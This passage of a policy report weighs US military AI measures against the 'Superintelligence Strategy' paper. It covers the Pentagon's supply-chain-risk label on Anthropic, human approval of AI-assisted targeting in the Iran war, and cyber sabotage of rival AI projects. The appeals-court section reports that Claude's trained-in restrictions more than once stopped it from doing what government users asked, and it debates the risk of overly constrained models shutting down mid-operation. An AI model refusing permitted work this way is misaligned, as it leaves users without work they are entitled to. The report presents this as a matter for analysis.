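The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms. A military should not have to ask a supplier's permission during a battle, and Hegseth said he had other vendors who made no such demands. The argument is a much weaker reason to punish the company for offering those terms. A restriction written openly into a contract is one of the easier risks for a buyer to manage, because the buyer can read it and decline to sign.

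### Two labels under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. Congress passed the earlier law, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign-made technology. No company had publicly received this label before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

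| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Reach | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and command | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the company | The law does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
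| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

The difference in the first row matters because it is hard to call a company an adversary when it has a top secret clearance and is still negotiating a contract. The 2018 act does not use the word "adversary", so the government had an easier case to make under it.

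### The August ruling in San Francisco

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act, even if it makes the Pentagon doubt the supplier.

Lin also found that the government had largely abandoned its technical argument. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that once Anthropic delivers a model to a military system, it cannot access the model, see what users ask it, or shut it down. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model before delivery. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

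The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. Department rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

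On free speech, the government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the dispute began only when he rejected the contract term. This argument has some force, because the refusal and the public criticism came so close together that timing alone cannot show which one led the government to act. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

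Her ruling also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which government lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The September ruling in Washington

The appeals court had already leaned toward the government on April 8, when it declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the San Francisco court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times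 the maximum value of its contract.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 act. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their reasoning as depending less on deliberate sabotage than on how Claude normally behaves. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

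The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favored more AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. In its view, the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks of a new technology in war.

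Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

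The majority is right that refusals are a real military problem. A model that declines a task during an operation has failed, whatever its maker intended. But testers can look for refusals before they approve a model, and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it. The main example in the San Francisco case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. If an unreliable product counts as a supply chain risk, the law could apply to almost any AI company, since all their models sometimes refuse or fail. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

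The two rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws. They conflict more directly on free speech, because the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from the same events. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

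The request was still pending on November 20, and the two sides had not announced a settlement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, since the full court rarely rehears cases. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those its contractors run, though contractors may still do unrelated business with Anthropic.

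### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software in place. After public criticism, it added wording in March against intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

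On paper, the two companies wanted similar terms. The main difference is that OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy, so the limit could loosen if the Pentagon rewrote the policy. Anthropic's limit would have stayed until Anthropic changed it. Amodei was criticizing a direct competitor, but his complaint is partly fair, because a promise to follow current policy adds little to that policy. OpenAI's control over its software may give it some practical influence, although the Pentagon could object to that for the same reasons it objected to Anthropic's terms.

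Google and xAI have probably accepted the lawful-use clause as well. Hegseth's January order requires it in all AI contracts, and the Pentagon made it a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil, where both companies now have models. The Pentagon has also added suppliers. At least five of the eight companies in its May 2026 expansion on classified networks were not among the four that won awards in 2025.

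Some employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's rivals, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Their employers' defense contracts show why limits set by individual suppliers are weak. If one company refuses a use and the others allow it, the Pentagon can switch suppliers, and the refusal protects the public only until it does. A limit would last longer if all the leading companies insisted on it, or if Congress wrote it into law.

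### Dependence on a few suppliers

The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon relies on a small number of companies. For nearly nine months, Gemini was the main model on GenAI.mil. The portal had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If Google had withdrawn Gemini that month, the Pentagon would have had no easy replacement on the portal. Relying on a single model also spreads its mistakes widely. If Gemini consistently misread a certain kind of supply report, every unit that used it for those reports could make the same error.

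Adding ChatGPT and Grok reduces this risk for ordinary office work, since a clerk can switch chatbots in a minute. Switching is much harder when a contractor has built one model into a larger system. The contractor has to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, connect the new one to the same data, and test the whole system again. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change.

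Anthropic cannot turn off a model once it has delivered it to a military system, so a company has less power over the military in this respect than the Pentagon feared. If relations broke down, the Pentagon would not immediately lose Claude, but it would stop receiving new versions. Its old model would quickly fall behind because rivals release better ones every few months.

The Pentagon could limit its dependence by requiring contractors to build systems that work with at least two models, and by keeping a second model tested and ready. This would cost more because testers would have to evaluate both models after every major update. Congress wants a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. Shared tests could lower the cost by showing more quickly whether a replacement performs as well.

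The government's treatment of Anthropic may make dependence on a single supplier worse. The best protection is to have many suppliers, and some companies may hesitate to sell to a customer that responds to a failed negotiation by trying to cut off their other business. Eight companies nevertheless agreed to work on classified networks only two months after the label, so the effect on large firms has evidently been small so far. It could be greater for a startup that cannot afford a long lawsuit.

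### The verdict on contracts

The contracts are an addition to the Superintelligence Strategy, which does not discuss how to buy AI or how many suppliers a military needs. The contracts serve the strategy's aim of getting AI into military use, and GenAI.mil has probably done more for everyday adoption than any other measure of the period. They could also be called a partial match, since a military that follows the strategy's advice on command and cyber operations needs a source of models.

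Superintelligence Strategy also does not address who should set limits on military use. It advises states to require a person's approval for any severe attack, but it includes no safeguard if a government ignores that advice. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons could have been a modest safeguard. Under the lawful-use clause that replaced it, the only safeguards are those that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules require.

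## AI in command decisions and the question of human approval

The Superintelligence Strategy calls for explicit human approval only for attacks where a mistake would do the most damage. The Pentagon's rules also do not require a person to approve every attack that a machine proposes. Since 2025 the US government has adopted AI for command decisions at least as eagerly as the strategy advised, but its new documents contain no similar rule about approval. In the war with Iran, US forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets, and a strike on the first day hit a girls' school.

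### What the strategy wants a person to approve

Hendrycks and colleagues call human oversight of key military decisions crucial, but they worry that the speed of events will reduce approval to a reflexive click. They therefore prioritize human approval of severe or escalatory attacks and write that approving every lower-level engagement "may be less important".

Superintelligence Strategy gives checks on minor engagements a lower priority but does not advise militaries to drop them, though a commander short of staff could easily read it as permission to do so. Under this advice, a base might let its defenses shoot down incoming drones without human approval, while a named officer would have to decide whether to attack a rival's missile-warning radar.

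### The 2010 flash crash and the idea of a "flash war"

The term "flash war" comes from an event in the US stock market on May 6, 2010. That afternoon, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and more than half of that drop took only minutes.

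An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the index soon recovered most of its loss. US regulators gave this account later that year, though prosecutors afterward also blamed a British trader who had flooded the market with orders he meant to cancel.

The programs did roughly what their owners had told them to do, and the damage came from how they reacted to one another. Superintelligence Strategy warns of something similar between armed forces. Suppose a drone mistakes a patrol boat's turn for an attack and fires. The other side's automated defenses strike the drone's launch site, and the first side's software classifies that strike as the start of an invasion. All this could take two minutes, while leaders might need an hour to learn what had happened.

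The analogy supports only part of the strategy's advice, because an automatic pause stopped the crash, and its five seconds were too short for anyone to deliberate. A military could copy this pause by programming drones to hold fire for some minutes after any unexpected clash, though the strategy does not suggest this.

But one side in a conflict can pause only its own forces, while an exchange can halt trading for everyone. The exchanges also canceled thousands of the most extreme trades afterward, which is impossible with missile strikes. These differences make the case for requiring human approval before escalatory attacks stronger than the market example suggests. However, no war has yet begun this way, and governments often hold back after an incident because they fear a larger war. That restraint helps little if software retaliates before the government learns of the incident.

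### Why approval weakens as decisions speed up

Suppose 42 targets are proposed each hour, and one officer needs ten minutes to check each one properly by studying a recent image, looking for signs of civilians and confirming where the information came from. Suppose also that 2% of proposals are wrong, a full check finds 90% of these errors, and a shorter check finds proportionally fewer. These figures are invented, but 42 an hour is close to the average pace of US strikes on the first day of the war with Iran.

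| Proposals per hour | Time for each | Errors the officer finds | Errors missed in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 90% | 0.3 |
| 42 | 86 seconds | 13% | 18 |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 3% | 93 |

Going from 6 proposals an hour to 42 multiplies the missed errors by about sixty, because there are more errors and the officer finds a smaller share of them. Habit probably makes this worse, since an officer who accepts every proposal is right 98% of the time and may come to see checking as wasted effort.

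The strategy's remedy works well in this example. If 5% of the 42 hourly proposals are severe, the officer reviews about two an hour and has nearly half an hour for each. But hiring more officers would also work. Seven could spend ten minutes on each proposal, and 21 could do so around the clock in three shifts. A military that can pay for a thousand strikes a day can afford 21 officers, so reflexive approval of planned strikes is largely a result of staffing decisions.

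Extra officers do not help when a decision must be made within seconds, as when missiles are approaching a ship. The strategy's tolerance for minor engagements without human approval is easiest to defend in those cases.

### Workflow automation in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses command decisions indirectly. In it, the White House wants the DoD to automate workflows, the steps staff follow to complete a task, in its main operational and supporting functions, and to make each successful automation permanent.

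Most of the candidate workflows are probably harmless. If software fills in maintenance forms badly, for example, a mechanic will notice. But operational functions include planning and targeting, and the Plan does not treat workflows that end in the use of force separately. It also does not define success. A targeting workflow could be judged successful for producing ten times as many targets or for producing fewer wrong ones, and a department that measures speed will tend to choose the first standard.

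Officers who permanently hand a job to AI also gradually lose the skill to notice when it does the job badly. They may keep approving its work after their approval has stopped being a real check. The department could reduce this risk by having staff periodically do the work manually, as airline pilots practice flying without the autopilot.

The Plan's defense chapter requires the military's use of AI to be secure and reliable but sets no rule on human approval. In another chapter, the White House asks the DoD to keep refining its Responsible AI frameworks, which are based on five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. One of these, "governable", calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

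Secretary Hegseth took this policy in a rather different direction in his January 2026 memorandum for the Department of War. In the passage on "Responsible AI", he rejected "utopian idealism", barred models with ideological tuning and called for models free of suppliers' usage limits, the demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic. He also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. None of this explicitly removes human judgment, but it does not strengthen it either.

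### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The most relevant older rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though some supervised defenses against incoming attacks are exempt.

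The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, according to Breaking Defense, but imposed no major new limits. What counts as "appropriate" judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, so the standard is flexible and hard to enforce.

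The directive also has a weakness that matters for software like Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform. If an operator selects the target, the weapon that attacks it is only semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. A system could find and rank the target, choose the aircraft and prepare the order, and the weapon would still avoid that review if an operator selected the target with one click. The directive therefore gives great legal weight to a click that Hendrycks and colleagues fear will become a reflex.

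*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, as a weapon system. Just Security published a more cautious view in July 2026, that the directive needs tighter definitions but not a complete overhaul. The CSIS proposal addresses the weak point better, because dividing one decision among several programs does not make it safer. Its main drawback is that ordinary planning software might also need senior review, so the definition would have to exclude programs that never pass on targets or orders.

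The Pentagon may already have changed these rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, as CSIS explains, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met it. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

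Some in Congress want a firmer rule. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Such a law would matter mainly because a defense secretary could not rewrite it, unlike a directive.

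### Nuclear weapons and strikes that endanger civilians

The rules on nuclear weapons come closer to the strategy's advice. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Because the promise includes actions that inform the decision, it covers the analysis of warning data as well as the launch order.

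In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy, and a later president can replace the nuclear posture review. Still, the act and the review both cover nuclear attack, the most escalatory kind, and both predate the Superintelligence Strategy.

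The US military has long required higher approval for some sensitive conventional strikes, whether or not AI is involved. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, commanders needed the defense secretary's permission for strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. Superintelligence Strategy similarly proposes reserving the most careful approval for the gravest attacks. Such a threshold works only if the estimate of civilian deaths is roughly right.

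### The January 2026 strategy and Agent Network

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 goes much further into command decisions than the Plan did. It starts seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader, and required first demonstrations to users within six months:

- Swarm Forge brings elite military units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
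- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Ender's Foundry is the simulation project.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years.
- Project Grant would use AI to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase that the memorandum does not explain.
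- GenAI.mil is the portal that gives staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents creates a playbook for AI agents in office work, which closely follows the Plan's action on workflows.

Agent Network is the most important of these for human approval. In planning, an agent might compare three ways of supplying an island base, and officers would have days to find its mistakes. In execution, agents might match aircraft to targets within seconds. "Decision support" implies that a person still decides, but "execution" could mean that agents carry out steps on their own. The public text does not specify which steps a person must approve. The memorandum's classified annexes may contain such a rule.

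There is little public evidence about the project, and most of it concerns its less dangerous uses. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, co-leads the project. The tool he linked to that command helps with supply and risk decisions. That is a sensible place to start, because an error in a supply plan usually wastes time and money before it leads to deaths.

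The memorandum's general instructions are more worrying than its description of Agent Network. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system will not do quite what its users intend. He says the department must remove obstacles in several processes, including testing and certification. He also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The requirements in Directive 3000.09 are not statutory, so the board could in principle waive them, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

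Hegseth's defenders can point out that slow decisions can also lead to deaths. A commander who takes an hour to approve a strike on a missile launcher may find that it has already fired. This is a good argument for faster analysis and communication, but not for accepting more errors. The memorandum gives no way of judging when the added risk has become too great.

The question will become more pressing if the Pentagon creates the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth has proposed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for planning the command.

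### Maven in the war with Iran

The best evidence on AI in command comes from the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system works. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can check the label. The software then compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result in the same program. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand among eight or nine systems.

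Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

AI has greatly sped up US military operations. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. They had struck more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The head of Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time for threat intelligence to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

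Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time to synchronize targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures may measure different steps, but the second is more informative about human approval because coordinating a strike involves people. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven and was asking Congress to support its expansion, so he had reason to stress Maven's successes.

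CSIS also claims that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigor or judgment. That is possible if officers use the time the software saves on data collection to check targets. A former head of the project said that staff once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. But the military can also use the time saved to cut staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the calculation above, just checking the targets at the first day's pace took 21 officers, about as many as the whole cell.

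More targets did not bring a quick victory. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington by July that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, and Iran was still attacking in November. Maven can help commanders strike faster, but they cannot use it to determine whether the strikes will achieve the war's aims.

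### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor, though other counts differ slightly. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike. The press accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date but disagree about how much AI was to blame.

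In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that an initial inquiry suggested a US strike had hit the school in Iran, probably because of an intelligence error. The school stood on land that had been part of a military base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information also identified the site as a school. Reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. It was unclear whether anyone had asked to compare it with newer images.

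An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that the targeting staff had missed the analyst's note and that military systems did not share data properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Better software might have helped by connecting the note to the target record.

Other reports give AI a larger role. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, fewer staff working to prevent civilian harm and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. AI gets more of the blame in the headline than in the summary beneath it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.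 David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not the finding of an inquiry.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Both companies have an interest in limiting their responsibility, but Amodei's uncertainty is plausible because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified systems.

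The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13, but the Pentagon had still not released them on November 26. CNN found that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

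The human and technical explanations are largely compatible. An old record could have entered Maven, risen in its ranking with thousands of others, and reached an officer who had little time and no newer image. If so, a person did approve the strike, but the approval failed because the officer relied on the same bad information as the machine. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September.

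The strategy's rule would probably not have prevented the strike either. Officers who believed the building was military would have seen an ordinary target, neither severe nor escalatory by the standards of a large air campaign. Applying a rule based on severity requires relying on the same records, which can be wrong.

A similar error once caused a crisis with a nuclear power. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had put the wrong building on the target list and databases held the embassy's old address. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and would have counted as escalatory under any reasonable definition, but nobody who approved it knew the building was the embassy.

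The embassy bombing also shows that such mistakes can happen without AI, and one known disaster among 13,000 targets isn't enough to tell whether Maven makes them more or less common. To find out, the Pentagon would need to investigate a sample of strikes and compare the error rate with that of earlier wars. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterward. Checking afterward is probably the most useful lesson from Minab, since it can improve the target list even when there was no time for a careful check beforehand.

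### Scale AI's Thunderforge contract

Scale AI's Thunderforge contract covers AI agents that help military planners draft and wargame courses of action. The contract gave Wang a commercial interest in AI for command. Scale's partners on the project include Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Scale said the agents would work under human oversight.

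Thunderforge helps with planning and does not fire weapons, so approving its output without thought is less dangerous than it would be in targeting. The more likely problem is that planners will consider only the three options the software offers. Indo-Pacific Command's later role in Agent Network suggests some continuity in what the military wants, but it does not show that Scale's work led to the newer project.

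Wang's interest in Scale is a reason to be skeptical of the advice to spread AI through command and control, because doing so would enlarge the market for Scale's products. That interest does not explain the warning about empty approvals, since a supplier gains little from telling customers that its product may weaken their judgment. Wang left Scale in June 2025 to lead AI work at Meta, before the government issued the Plan, but he stayed on Scale's board.

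### The verdict on command and approval

The government's measures match the Superintelligence Strategy on adoption. The strategy called for AI in command and control, and the Pentagon has used Maven in a major war, started Agent Network and asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal 2027. The match is again weak evidence that the strategy influenced the government, because Project Maven began eight years before the strategy was published.

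Neither the Plan nor the public text of the January 2026 strategy requires human approval for severe attacks. Older rules fill part of the gap. The nuclear policies cover the gravest case well, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but doesn't tie it to the severity of the attack. Neither specifically covers an AI system's recommendation to make a conventional attack on another nuclear power, such as a strike on its radar or command posts. In practice, a president or senior commander would almost certainly want to make that decision. The danger is greater when the software has mislabeled the target, or when an exchange of fire is already moving faster than they can follow.

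## AI for cyberattack and for sabotaging rival AI projects

The third military task in the Superintelligence Strategy is to use AI in cyberattacks. The strategy's deterrence idea, MAIM, also depends on cyberattack, because a state must be able to disable a rival's AI project, preferably without bombing it. The AI Action Plan recommends neither using AI in cyberattacks nor sabotaging rival AI projects. Other US measures pay for offensive cyber operations and for AI at Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, but none of the main public documents names foreign AI projects as targets for sabotage.

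### Two uses of cyberattack

The military section of Superintelligence Strategy treats AI hacking as an ordinary capability. In a war, a military might use it to break into an enemy's air defense network or supply system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to help mainly by increasing the number of such attacks. If an attack on one of 500 supply depots fails, the military can try the next.

Sabotaging an AI project leaves much less room for failure than wartime hacking. There may be only one or two targets, likely among the best-guarded networks in the country. The attacker has to succeed before the project is finished, probably in peacetime, and a failed attempt could cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. A military could therefore be very good at wartime hacking and still be unable to carry out the sabotage MAIM requires.

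Superintelligence Strategy lists a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure among the "superweapons" that AI might produce. It also warns that pursuing a superweapon could tempt rivals to attack first. A state that took the paper's advice on cyber offense far enough might therefore give its rivals a reason to sabotage it. The paper does not explain at what point ordinary cyber offense becomes a superweapon.

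### What MAIM requires

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project first needs intelligence on whether the project exists, how far along it is, and whether it is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service. It then needs cyberattacks prepared in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes, the last resort, are probably unnecessary.

The strategy's table of tame and hard problems lists preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers as tame, and watching rival projects and deciding when to act as hard. The ranking is reasonable, since an attack on the wrong project could start a conflict for nothing, but "tame" is a little optimistic. Gaining access to a well-guarded network can take months or years, and a routine update can remove that access overnight. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches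 at record rates in the summer of 2026. A flaw that a military saves for a future crisis is now more likely to be patched before the crisis comes.

The strategy's model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before outside researchers exposed it in 2010. Stuxnet shows that a hidden attack on a guarded site can work, but its effect was limited because Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching. Delaying an AI project would help only if the attacker could repeat the sabotage or use the time to negotiate.

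If cyberattacks failed, the threat of physical strikes would remain, as Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers showed. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could not escape this threat by building data centers underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

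### The Plan's cyber defense actions

The White House writes in the Plan that AI will become more useful for both cyber offense and cyber defense as it gets better at coding. The actions it then recommends are all defensive:

- The Department of Homeland Security would lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), through which critical infrastructure sectors such as power and water would exchange warnings about threats to AI security.
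- The same department would issue guidance to companies on fixing flaws specific to AI, and federal agencies would tell companies about the AI flaws they know of.
- AI used where safety is at stake should be secure by design and able to detect tampering, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The intelligence agencies would also publish a standard for checking their own AI.
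- Agencies would add AI to their playbooks for responding to cyber incidents.
- The Pentagon, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and intelligence agencies would help leading AI developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders.

The Plan also recommends testing frontier models for their ability to assist cyberattacks. The White House reasons that because American models lead the field, their capabilities show what adversaries will soon have. These tests are for defense, but the government can also learn from them how to use the models in its own attacks.

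The Plan's measures for sharing threat intelligence partly match the strategy's chapter on nonproliferation. Superintelligence Strategy proposes that security agencies tell AI companies more about adversaries' hacking methods, through a program like the one that already serves US electric utilities. The AI-ISAC is similar, but it is meant for infrastructure operators in general. The Plan's action on helping AI developers is closer to this proposal, though the White House does not specify what the agencies would share.

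### How better defenses affect deterrence

Measures that prevent the theft of AI models, such as checking staff carefully and limiting who can reach training systems, usually also make sabotage harder. The Plan's rule against adversaries' technology in the energy and telecommunications systems that serve AI sites would close off another route of attack. The White House also wants AI systems to detect tampering, which is the kind of covert sabotage on which MAIM relies.

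This puts the Plan somewhat at odds with "Superintelligence Strategy", which calls security against the most capable states implausible. The paper says such security could take years to achieve, would drive out the Chinese researchers who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most US AI companies, and would raise the risk of escalation.

Suppose a rival thinks covert sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous American project, and better security cuts this to 20%. The rival fears the project as much as before but has mostly lost its quietest option. It may give up, or it may turn to open cyberattacks or missiles sooner. Superintelligence Strategy favors cyberattack as a way to avoid physical strikes, so its approach depends on AI projects staying somewhat vulnerable.

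No US government is likely to leave its companies open to Chinese hackers for the sake of stability. The weaknesses that would let China sabotage US AI projects would also let it steal their models and speed up its own work. The White House's defensive actions are therefore sensible even for someone who accepts MAIM, but they make cyberattack, one of MAIM's main tools, less dependable.

### US offensive policy outside the Plan

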